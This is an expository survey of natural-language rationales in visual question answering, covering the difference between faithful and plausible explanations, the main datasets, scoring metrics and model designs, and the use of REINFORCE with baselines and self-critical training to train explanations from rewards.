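# Natural-language rationales for visual question answering trained with reinforcement learning

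## What a rationale is and what it means for it to be faithful

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the open-ended form of the task and collected about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images. Some questions require only counting ("How many slices of pizza are there?"), while others require knowledge of the world ("Does this person have 20/20 vision?"). Almost nine in ten answers are a single word, which keeps the scoring simple. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave the same answer.

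A one-word answer doesn't show why the model chose it, so many VQA models also write a rationale, a text that explains the answer. For example, a model asked whether a plate of food is a healthy meal might answer "yes" and add that the table holds a variety of vegetables. A rationale can be a single sentence like this or the long chain of thought, sometimes several paragraphs, that many current models write before they answer.

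Asked whether a man in a photograph is dressed formally, a model answered "no" and gave a rationale that mentions his tie. *S3C* (Suo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents this as an error of an earlier model, in contrast to its own method, which rewards rationales that make the right answer more probable. Any reader can see that the tie does not support "no". If the model had answered "yes", the rationale would have fit the answer, but a reader still would not know whether the tie had affected that answer.

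### How a model writes a sentence

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the image, the question and whatever text it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text so far is "the answer is", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.25. Random drawing will produce "no" about one time in four, and every later word will then continue a text that contains "no". The probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_T$, given image $I$ and question $Q$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

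$$p(w \mid I, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid I, Q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Training changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The simplest kind of training adjusts them to make each next token of a human-written text more probable. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, trained the model that made the formal-dress error this way, by minimising the sum of $-\log p$ over the tokens of human-written answers and explanations. If the human answer is "yes", that token adds about 0.36 to the sum when the model gives it a probability of 0.7, and about 1.39 when the model gives it 0.25. The sum doesn't measure whether a sentence about a tie describes how the model arrived at "yes", so a model can do well on it by learning what people tend to write after "yes, because" about similar pictures.

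### Three ways to combine answer and rationale

The oldest arrangement uses two modules. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes the PJ-X model, in which one module picks an answer from the 3,000 most frequent ones. A second module then takes the image, the question and that answer and writes a post-hoc explanation, a sentence supporting the answer. This arrangement is practical because the second module can learn to explain an answering model whose parameters stay fixed. The second module can also fit its sentence to the answer, which is necessary because a
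sentence like "because they are Vancouver police" explains something only if the reader knows that the question was whether these people can arrest someone and that the answer was "yes".

But the second module starts from an existing answer. Although it uses some of the first module's internal features, it doesn't have to cite the evidence that the first module used. In an earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) gave their model two attention maps, one for answering and one for explaining, which show how heavily it weighted each region of the image. On a photograph of a skier, the answering map concentrated on the skis and legs, while the explaining map picked out other evidence. They accepted that the text might not reflect the decision process. They aimed to produce justifications, which *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata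 and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes from introspective explanations. If a system classifies a bird as a Western Grebe, "because it has red eyes" is a justification, since it points to visible evidence that fits the answer. "Because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspective explanation, since it describes the network itself. Justifications may well serve a layperson better, but they aren't meant to describe how the network reached its answer.

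In self-rationalization, one model generates both the answer and the rationale, so there is no second module. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes NLX-GPT as writing a single string of the form "the answer is … because …". NLX-GPT also omits the detector that earlier systems used to propose image regions likely to contain objects. Without the detector or a separate answering model, it ran about fifteen times faster than the best previous system. Sammani and colleagues also claimed that generating the answer and explanation together ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer.

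Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large model trained to answer and to imitate human rationales could learn to do both well without relying on shared information in its parameters. They then tested for a link between answers and rationales in models for text-only tasks. They added noise to the input to see whether answers and rationales held up or degraded together, and checked whether the same input words mattered to both. The models did well on both tests, which is encouraging, but Wiegreffe and colleagues treat such association as necessary for faithfulness and do not claim that it is sufficient. NLX-GPT also generates its answer before its rationale. When it answered "no" to the question about formal dress, it had not yet generated the words about the tie, so they cannot have influenced the answer.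 At best they could describe some earlier computation that contributed to both.

Putting the rationale first removes that obstacle. Lai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Faithful Natural Language Explanation Using Multi-Level Contrastive Learning in VQA*, trained a model to write "because …" and then "so the answer is …". With $r$ for the rationale and $a$ for the answer, the probability of the pair splits into two factors:

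$$p(r, a \mid I, Q) = p(r \mid I, Q)\; p(a \mid I, Q, r)$$

The rationale is now one of the inputs to the answer. Once the model has written that the man wears a tie, those words can make it more likely to answer "yes". A long chain of thought can also contain intermediate results that the answer depends on.

The answer can depend on the rationale, but it need not. The second factor, $p(a \mid I, Q, r)$, is also conditioned on the image and the question, so it could be the same whatever $r$ contains. The model would then write about the tie and answer as if it had written nothing. Collecting outputs cannot settle whether this is happening because, by the rules of probability, a model that fixed its answer first and then wrote a rationale to fit could produce the same pairs with the same frequencies. Even in a model that writes the rationale first, the answer may be nearly determined internally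 before the first word of the rationale appears.

One could make the answer depend only on the rationale by hiding the image and question from the module that produces the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried the equivalent with commonsense questions in text, and accuracy fell. Given human-written rationales and the answer choices, a model chose correctly 84.8% of the time without the question and 90.4% with it on one version of the dataset. On a second version, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. With rationales written by another model, accuracy was much lower, at 53.5% on the first version. People write rationales to accompany a question rather than replace it, so "he is wearing a tie" is a poor basis for an answer without the question. Even with this design, the rationale may not be faithful, since the module that writes it may first choose an answer and then word the text to lead there.

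*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares the two orders directly in eight open models, using over 5,000 pairs of images that differ by one object, which an image editor had removed. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved and checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. In the formal-dress case, if erasing the tie lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raised that of "no" from 0.1 to 0.7, the shift would be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the explanation should mention the tie. If the probabilities did not move, there would be less reason to mention it. Across the eight models, explanations written after the answer tracked these shifts more closely than rationales written before it. The models were prompted to explain themselves, with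 any built-in reasoning mode switched off where possible, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. Mentioning an influential object is also only one part of reporting how an answer came about. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that writing a rationale before the answer makes it faithful.

### Four properties of a rationale

*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader, regardless of what produced the answer. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a man in a jacket and tie, answers "yes", and gives the rationale "he is wearing a tie". Most readers would accept that. But if nearly every question of this kind in the training data had the answer "yes", the model may have learned to answer "yes" even for a man in swimming trunks. The rationale would still be plausible, although the tie played no part in the answer. Sammani and colleagues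 describe the same behaviour in VQA models that answer that grass is green and bananas are yellow regardless of the picture.

In a more extreme case, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Their rationales often described an image that would support the chosen answer, and looked no different from rationales written with a real image present. The correct answers therefore did not come from the visual features the rationales described.

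*Consistency* means that the conclusion of the rationale matches the answer given. The formal-dress output fails here, as does an example from Lai and colleagues in which the model gives people skiing as the reason it is summer. Changing "no" to "yes" would repair the formal-dress output, but consistency is only a relation between two pieces of text, and it is easy to achieve. A program could toss a coin for the answer, then print "he is wearing a tie" for heads and "he is wearing a T-shirt" for tails. Its rationales would always be consistent with its answers, even though the coin toss determined every answer.

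*Grounding* means that what the rationale says about the image is true. The formal-dress rationale is grounded in what it says about the tie, because the man has one. But if he is standing in a ballroom, the model might answer "yes" because of the chandeliers while its rationale mentions only the tie. A judge comparing the rationale with the image would find no fault, even though cropping out the chandeliers would change the answer.

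*Faithfulness* means that the rationale reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. A faithful rationale need not have the other properties. If a model mistakes a lanyard for a tie and answers "yes" on that basis, the rationale "he is wearing a tie" is faithful even though it is false, and it would help an engineer find the error. Even the original output could be faithful if the model had learned to count ties as evidence against formal dress, which is unlikely but can't be ruled out from the output alone.

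### Why the distinction is easy to lose

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. It illustrates the difference with a separate text generator trained on human explanations, which is how PJ-X works. Such training favours plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about persuasive explanations. For example, a judge who reads a convincing account of why a program rates a defendant likely to reoffend, and mistakes it for the program's actual reasoning, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

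Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Whether the model's answer is correct does not settle the question either, since a wrong answer also has causes, and a faithful rationale would report them. A design that supposedly explains itself, such as one that writes the rationale before the answer, has to pass the same tests as any other. They also thought it pointless to ask whether a method is always faithful, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. The useful questions are how faithful it is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with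 Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

Recent papers use "faithful" in different senses. Lai and colleagues put the word in their title and asked three people whether each explanation was consistent with its answer, which does not test faithfulness by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. Other recent work keeps closer to the stricter sense. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, require the parts of a rationale to be causally relevant to the answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) separately scores the rationale's agreement with the decision, its grounding in the image, and the decision's sensitivity to the rationale. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought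 consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, state explicitly that they use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the final answer and the written reasoning, which is consistency. They say they stop there because the causal role of a rationale inside a model is hard to measure directly at scale.

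## Learning rationales from human-written explanations

Researchers first taught VQA models to write rationales by having them imitate explanations that people had written. Each training example consists of an image $I$, a question $Q$, an answer $a$ and a reference explanation $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_T$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the same sum of $-\log p$ that NLX-GPT's training uses, here for the explanation alone and with $\theta$ for the model's parameters:

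$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid I, Q, a, w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

At each position the model receives the earlier words of the reference, regardless of what it would have written itself. Suppose the reference is "he is wearing a tie" and, after "he is wearing a", the model gives "tie" a probability of 0.3 and "jacket" 0.4. Training will lower the probability of "jacket", even if the man in the photograph is also wearing a jacket. It will push "jacket" down harder than "banana", because the push on each competing word is proportional to the probability the model gave it.

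Most systems also learn to answer, which adds a second term to the loss. In *VQA-E*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2018) used the unweighted sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ and had both parts of their network use a shared representation of the image and question. Learning to explain raised answer accuracy from 61.8% to 63.5%. When they replaced the explanations with randomly chosen captions of the same images, accuracy fell to 58.7%, so the gain did not come merely from practice at describing images. They suggest that a network that has to explain its answer can no longer rely on guessing from the question. However, the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

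### Where the explanations come from

Park and colleagues built VQA-X, the dataset on which most of these systems are compared. People find it hard to explain obvious answers, such as why they call a banana yellow, so Park and colleagues chose questions that earlier annotators estimated only someone aged nine or over could answer. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. According to a shorter account by Park and colleagues, the people who wrote the explanations saw the image, question and answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because". Most training questions have one explanation, while validation and test questions have three each. The 41,817 explanations average under nine words.

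The people who wrote these explanations justified an answer they had already been given, and they knew nothing about any model. Some of their explanations hardly depend on the image. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) point out in *e-ViL* that anyone who knows the answer is "surfing" can guess that the explanation will mention riding a wave on a surfboard.

Training on captions would be cheaper than collecting explanations, since captioned photographs are plentiful. When Park and colleagues tried this, raters judged the resulting sentences at least as good as a human explanation in 34.5% of cases, compared with 45.1% for a model trained on explanations. Li and colleagues rewrote captions into explanations for their dataset, also called VQA-E. For each question and answer, a program finds the caption whose words are closest in meaning, turns the question and answer into a statement, and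 merges the relevant part of that statement into the caption. Removing matches below a similarity threshold left explanations for 41% of the original questions.

Coverage depends heavily on what the captions mention. The method worked for 90% of questions beginning "what sport is" but only 4% of those beginning "do you". Raters gave the retained explanations 4.23 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 2.72 for the unmodified captions. But Kayser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters accepted only 66.5% of VQA-E's explanations as support for the answer. A model came within three points of that figure, and Kayser and colleagues left the dataset out of their own benchmark.

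A-OKVQA pairs each question with an answer and a rationale. Answering usually requires commonsense or outside knowledge as well as the picture. Suo and colleagues use it alongside VQA-X because it covers a broader range of knowledge.

*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) generates explanations without human writers. It uses computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each image comes with a scene graph that records all the objects, their properties and their positions, and each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from that graph. Salewski and colleagues ran the program, recorded the objects it picked out, dropped irrelevant properties and filled in a sentence template. For example, if the question is how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball, the program finds one, and the explanation states that a cyan cylinder is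 to the right of the ball. The dataset contains 3.6 million explanations, which use only 96 different words.

These explanations are correct by construction and mention every object that the answer depends on. They are also nearly faithful to the small program, but a neural network that learns to reproduce them may reach its answers in some other way.

| Dataset | Questions with explanations | Images | Source of the explanations |
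|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 32,886 | 28,180 photographs | People completing a "because" clause |
| VQA-E | 269,786 | 108,325 photographs | Captions merged with the question and answer |
| A-OKVQA | 24,903 | about 23,700 photographs | People |
| CLEVR-X | 849,948 | 85,000 synthetic scenes | Templates filled from scene graphs |

### Scoring an explanation

The cheapest way to score a generated explanation is to count the words it shares with a reference. BLEU-4, which came from machine translation, does this for sequences of one to four words. For each length $n$, it takes $p_n$, the share of $n$-word sequences in the generated sentence that also occur in a reference. It then combines the four shares, with a factor $B$ that penalises sentences shorter than the reference:

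$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Suppose the answer is that the man is dressed formally and the reference is "he is wearing a tie". The sentence "he is wearing a T-shirt" shares four of its five words, three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences with the reference. It scores 0.67, although it supports the opposite answer. "The man has a jacket and tie" is a good explanation, but it scores 0 because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over a test set, so zeros are rare, but the metric still rewards matching phrases.

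CIDEr, which researchers developed for image captions, gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, so "tie" counts for more than "is". It turns a generated sentence $c$ and each of the $m$ references $s_j$ into lists of weighted counts, $g_n(c)$ and $g_n(s_j)$, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g_n(s_j)\rVert}$$

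The final score is the average of the results for $n$ from 1 to 4, multiplied by a constant, which is why published CIDEr scores often exceed 100. The weighting makes the metric more sensitive to important words, but the metric still measures similarity to a reference.

The number of references matters too. On CLEVR-X, Salewski and colleagues found that BLEU-4 needed nearly three references per question to reach 95% of the value it had with all of them, while CIDEr needed only one. But CLEVR-X explanations vary mainly in wording and order, whereas explanations of photographs can cite quite different facts. In an example from Kayser and colleagues, the answer to "Is the girl happy?" is "yes", and either her big smile or the goal her team has just scored would be a good reason. Weighting cannot make a sentence about the goal resemble one about the smile.

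Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic metrics with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if a metric ordered the explanations exactly as people did, was 0.22 for BLEU-4 and 0.25 for CIDEr. The best metric reached only 0.29. CIDEr's correlation was 0.40 on VQA-X but 0.09 on a dataset of film scenes that call for speculation about people's motives.

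Kayser and colleagues therefore based their benchmark, e-ViL, on human ratings. A rater first answers the question, and the researchers discard the rating if that answer is wrong. The rater then judges whether the explanation justifies the answer, given the image and the question, by choosing "yes" (1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). Three people rate each explanation, and the model's explanation score is the average rating, usually multiplied by 100. Two "yes" ratings and one "weak no" give 78. The sample for each model includes only questions that the model answered correctly, so a model that got only a few easy questions right could still score well. To prevent this, e-ViL also multiplies the explanation score by the answer accuracy.

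This scale can credit both the smile and the goal, which makes it better than counting words. It also penalises sentences that misdescribe the picture, so it detects some failures of grounding. But like any human rating, it measures plausibility. Human-written explanations received the highest explanation score on VQA-X, 84.5, even though the people who wrote them had never seen any of the models. Kayser and colleagues list faithfulness as a question for future work.

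### The main designs

The PJ-X model, which Park and colleagues published with the VQA-X dataset, became the model for later work in the field. An attention map guides the module that writes its explanations. Removing that map lowered the share of explanations that raters found at least as good as a person's from 45.1% to 40.1%.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people judge if the model had answered correctly. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. They judged correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% without an explanation. This suggests that explanations can help people catch a system's errors, but it is weaker evidence about the system's reasons, because the explaining module receives the predicted answer as input and its sentence can reveal that answer. For example, if the correct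 answer to a question about formal dress is "yes" and the explanation mentions a T-shirt, the reader can infer that the model answered "no".

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that PJ-X's explanations justify its answers without reflecting how it computed them. Their system divides the image into objects, such as a surfer or a surfboard, and an answering module gives each object a weight. An explaining module then uses the weighted objects to write a sentence. When a noun in that sentence relies strongly enough on an object, the system links the two and highlights them in the same colour.

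Wu and Mooney also filtered the human explanations used to train the explaining module. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from a network's gradients how much each part of an image contributed to an output. For every training question, they listed how much each object contributed to the predicted answer and to the human explanation. If the two lists differed too much, they dropped the explanation. For example, they would drop an explanation about the waves if the answer "surfing" had come mainly from the surfer. They also dropped explanations for questions that the answering module got wrong, and added a loss term that made the remaining pairs of lists more similar. Towards the end of training, about 30% of the human explanations still could not be traced to the objects behind the answer. Either those explanations cited evidence that the model had not used, or the explaining module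 had not learned to connect their words to the right objects.

Wu and Mooney checked the result with LIME, which estimates each object's influence by hiding random sets of objects and recording how the answer changes. They scored how well the objects linked to words matched the influential objects, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With LIME allowed two objects per question, the score was about 0.60 when the training explanations were a random sample, 0.65 after filtering and 0.70 with the extra loss term. The score on their other check, which reused the Grad-CAM comparison, rose more, from 0.38 to 0.56, but the LIME result is better evidence because training had directly optimised the quantity used in the Grad-CAM check.

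The system's explanations are partly faithful. Their nouns tend to point to objects that influenced the answer, which no one had shown for PJ-X. But the system links only 1.6 words per explanation on average, and it links only words for objects. In "the man is riding a wave on a surfboard", nothing checks whether the model used the fact that the man is riding, or how it got from there to "surfing". The LIME score also compares objects by appearance, so a link to the wrong surfer could still score well.

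On CLEVR-X, where Salewski and colleagues trained both systems, PJ-X had the higher CIDEr score, 640 against 567, while Wu and Mooney's system answered far more questions correctly, 80.3% against 63.0%. The CIDEr scores cover only the questions each system got right, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the system that was better at producing the expected explanations was clearly not the one that was better at answering.

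In both systems the answer is fixed before the explanation begins. Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, let explanations help choose the answer. A standard VQA model proposes its ten most likely answers. For each one, the system retrieves eight human explanations from the training set that accompanied the same answer to similar questions about similar images. A second network, the verifier, then gives each explanation a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how well it supports the candidate. The final score of an answer $a$ is its original probability times the best score among its retrieved explanations $\mathcal{X}_a$:

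$$\tilde{P}(a \mid Q, I) = P(a \mid Q, I)\,\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}_a} S(Q, I, a, x)$$

One example pairs a photograph of a train with the question of whether this is an Asian country. The original model gave "no" a score of 0.88 and "yes" a score of 0.79. The verifier then gave 0.17 to the explanations for "no", which included one about English wording on a train, and 0.97 to those for "yes", which included one about Japanese signs. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.15 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes", so the answer changed to "yes", which was correct.

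With a base model trained only on VQA-X, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.7%. Most of that gain came from training the network alongside the verifier, since accuracy was still 77.8% without the final reweighting. The explanations came from other photographs, so a sentence about Japanese signs can help select "yes" for an image that has none. Such an explanation helps determine the answer, as faithfulness requires, but may not be grounded in the image.

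Wu and colleagues also tried model-generated explanations for each candidate, which helped slightly less. VQA-X contains explanations only for correct answers, and the generator's explanations tended to support the correct answer even when it was given a wrong one to explain. Wu and colleagues put "faithful" in quotation marks and acknowledge that text from a model trained to imitate people may not fully reflect how the system works, and that a reasonable explanation could persuade users to accept a wrong answer.

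Later designs improved mainly through better pretrained components. Kayser and colleagues' own system, e-UG, encodes the image regions and the question with UNITER, a network pretrained on images paired with text. It then passes the result and the predicted answer to the language model GPT-2, which writes the explanation. On VQA-X, e-UG had an explanation score, a measure of plausibility, of 71.5, compared with 65.4 for PJ-X and 63.2 for Wu and Mooney's system, which has the best claim to faithfulness of the three.

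RVT, another system in the comparison, gave GPT-2 little information about the image beyond the names of detected objects, yet its explanation score of 67.1 also beat both older systems. A fluent language model can evidently write convincing explanations from little visual information. The more detailed image input did help e-UG stay faithful to the image, as raters marked 15.9% of its explanations as untrue to the image, compared with 20.4% for RVT. But about a quarter of each system's explanations failed to justify the answer.

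Suo and colleagues report that NLX-GPT, which generates its answer and explanation as a single string, scored 110.6 on CIDEr on VQA-X, compared with 74.1 for e-UG. Its human rating was only slightly higher, at 73.7 compared with 71.4. Much of what NLX-GPT learned was apparently how to match the wording of the reference explanations. Suo and colleagues' own reward-trained system scored higher than NLX-GPT on both measures. On the harder questions of A-OKVQA, NLX-GPT's human rating was 46.9.

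Later supervised work added visual explanations to the written ones. Li, Vosselman and Yang (2025), in *Multimodal Rationales for Explainable Visual Question Answering*, trained a system called MRVQA to produce an answer, a sentence explaining it and boxes around the relevant objects. Asked whether all the zebras in a photograph face the same way, it can answer "no", write that one zebra looks in the opposite direction and draw a box around that zebra. For training data, they matched nouns in VQA-E to existing object annotations. Two people then spent two weeks removing irrelevant boxes and adding missing ones, for 33,726 questions. The boxes help readers see what the sentence refers to, and training on them improved the text slightly.

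MRVQA returns to separate outputs for answer and text. When Li, Vosselman and Yang had a version of the system generate both as one string, as NLX-GPT does, its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 70.4%. They compensate for the separation with a text alignment loss, which pulls the internal features that produce the sentence towards those that produce the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos(f_{\text{text}}, f_{\text{answer}})$$

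With this term, BLEU-4 rose from 15.1 to 17.0. The term makes two internal vectors similar, which may well encourage related outputs. It doesn't measure whether the sentence supports the answer, and the vectors would also be similar if both encoded the same guess based on the question.

### The limits of imitation

VQA-X has explanations for about 29,500 training questions, while VQA v2, the dataset it draws on, has about 444,000 questions. Imitation can only use the questions that have explanations. Suo and colleagues selected about 90,000 more questions from VQA v2 that looked worth explaining, but these had only answers. Synthetic explanations are cheaper, but VQA-E mostly covers what captions mention, and CLEVR-X covers only scenes of coloured blocks.

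A training question in VQA-X usually has only one human-written explanation, so the loss can't distinguish a different good explanation from a bad one. If the human explanation cites the girl's smile, for example, the loss penalises a model for citing the goal, which is also a good reason, in the same way that it penalises a false sentence about a balloon.

More examples and more references would not ensure that a model's rationale supports its answer. In the training data, the human explanation always accompanies the human answer, so the two already agree. Cross-entropy training never has the model write a whole explanation and compare it with its own answer, so the model can make mismatches like the formal-dress error without being penalised in training. The alignment terms of Wu and Mooney and of MRVQA add a link between internal quantities, but not between the explanation's content and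 the model's answer. Li and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by proposing reinforcement learning, which scores sentences the model has written itself and was already used in image captioning.

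## How a reward can train a sentence

Reinforcement learning can train a model without requiring it to match a human sentence. The model writes its own whole sentence, a scorer gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring sentences more probable. The scorer can be a metric such as CIDEr, another neural network or a person. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it might write for a given image and question. A response sampled from the policy is a rollout, and its score is the reward.

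Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained text generators this way because imitation trains a model only on correct beginnings. In use, the model continues its own words, so one early mistake leads to text unlike its training data, and errors accumulate. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the human sentence as the target. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write it twice. Scoring the finished sentence avoids this problem.

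### Why the score can't flow back through the words

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through every calculation to find how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. This fails when the model samples a word. Suppose the model gives "tie" a probability of 0.40 and "jacket" 0.60, and it draws "jacket". Raising "tie" to 0.401 would almost certainly leave the word unchanged, and so the sentence and its score. Very occasionally the word would change and the score would jump. The derivative is therefore either zero or undefined, so it doesn't show which way to move the parameter. Using a smooth neural network as the scorer doesn't help, because the jump occurs between the probabilities and the words. Cross-entropy training avoids the problem because it uses the probability of a word that a person chose instead of drawing one.

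The average score over all possible sentences, however, does change smoothly with the parameters. Leaving the image and question out of the notation, it is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{w} p_\theta(w)\, r(w)$$

where $r(w)$ is the reward for sentence $w$. Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ sentences of ten words.

### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate the gradient of such an average from samples, with a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. The parameters affect how probable a sentence is, but not what reward it would get. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

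$$\nabla J = \sum_w r(w)\,\nabla p_\theta(w) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[r(w)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over sentences that the model produces. We can therefore sample a sentence from the model, score it, and use $r(w)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w)$ as an estimate of the gradient. The factor $\nabla \log p_\theta(w)$ is the gradient that imitation would use if a person had written the sentence. In effect, the model imitates its own sentences, with a strength set by the reward. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable.

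Every word in the sentence gets the same multiplier. If "he is wearing a tie and a hat" scores badly because there is no hat, "tie" gets the same low multiplier as "hat". Separating the effects of the two words takes many samples, including some that mention a tie but no hat.

### Subtracting a baseline

An estimate from one sentence is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward. The difference $r(w) - b$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the sentence scored than the baseline. Subtracting $b$ doesn't bias the estimate, provided $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled sentence, because the extra term averages to zero:

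$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w)\big] = b \sum_w \nabla p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla \sum_w p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model can write only two sentences about the formally dressed man. It writes "he is wearing a tie" with probability 0.4, for a reward of 0.9, and "he is wearing a jacket" with probability 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A single parameter $\theta$ controls the probability of the first sentence, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability is then $1-p = 0.6$ for the tie sentence and $-p = -0.4$ for the jacket sentence. The true gradient is

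$$0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times (-0.4) = 0.072$$

It is positive, so the tie sentence should become more probable. But without a baseline, drawing the jacket sentence gives an estimate of $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$, which has the wrong sign. Because the jacket sentence received a positive reward, training makes it more probable even though it is the worse of the two. With a step size of 1, that draw would lower the probability of the tie sentence from 0.40 to 0.34, while drawing the tie sentence instead would raise it to 0.53.

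| Baseline | Estimate after drawing "tie" | Estimate after drawing "jacket" | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.540 | −0.240 | 0.072 | 0.146 |
| 0.60, reward of the more probable sentence | 0.180 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.0078 |
| 0.72, average reward | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.0009 |
| 0.78, best possible | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0 |

The average is the same in every row, but the variance differs greatly. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, derive the baseline that minimises it by setting the derivative of the variance with respect to $b$ to zero:

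$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla \log p_\theta(w)\rVert^2\, r(w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla \log p_\theta(w)\rVert^2\big]}$$

This baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to sentences with larger gradients. It removes all the variance in the example only because there are two sentences and one parameter. A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance. In this example, any value above 1.56 would give noisier estimates than no baseline.

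Computing $b^*$ exactly would require a separate gradient for every rollout, so Hao and colleagues approximate it by averaging the rewards, each weighted by the length of its response. They compared this with GRPO, a now common method that uses the plain average reward over a question's rollouts. Accuracy on a single attempt differed by at most about half a point on three sets of mathematics problems, so having a sensible baseline seems to matter more than having the best one.

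### Self-critical sequence training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, took the baseline from the model's own greedy output. This is the sentence $\hat{w}$ that the model writes when it picks the most probable word at every step:

$$\nabla J \approx \big(r(w) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w)$$

In the example, the greedy output is the jacket sentence. Sampling it again changes nothing, but sampling the tie sentence makes that sentence more probable. In general, training raises the probability of samples that score higher than the greedy output and lowers the probability of those that score lower. The method needs one extra sentence per image, whereas MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues' system, had to train an additional predictor for its baseline.

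Both teams began with a model already trained by imitation, because a model that picks words at random would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding. Rennie and colleagues then used CIDEr as the reward on 113,287 photographs with five human captions each. Imitation alone gave a CIDEr score of 90.9 on test images. MIXER reached 101.9 without a baseline and 104.9 with a learned one, and self-critical training reached 106.3. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the score. In another model, self-critical training generally gave less noisy gradients than a learned baseline, except in the first pass through the data, when most samples scored far below the greedy caption.

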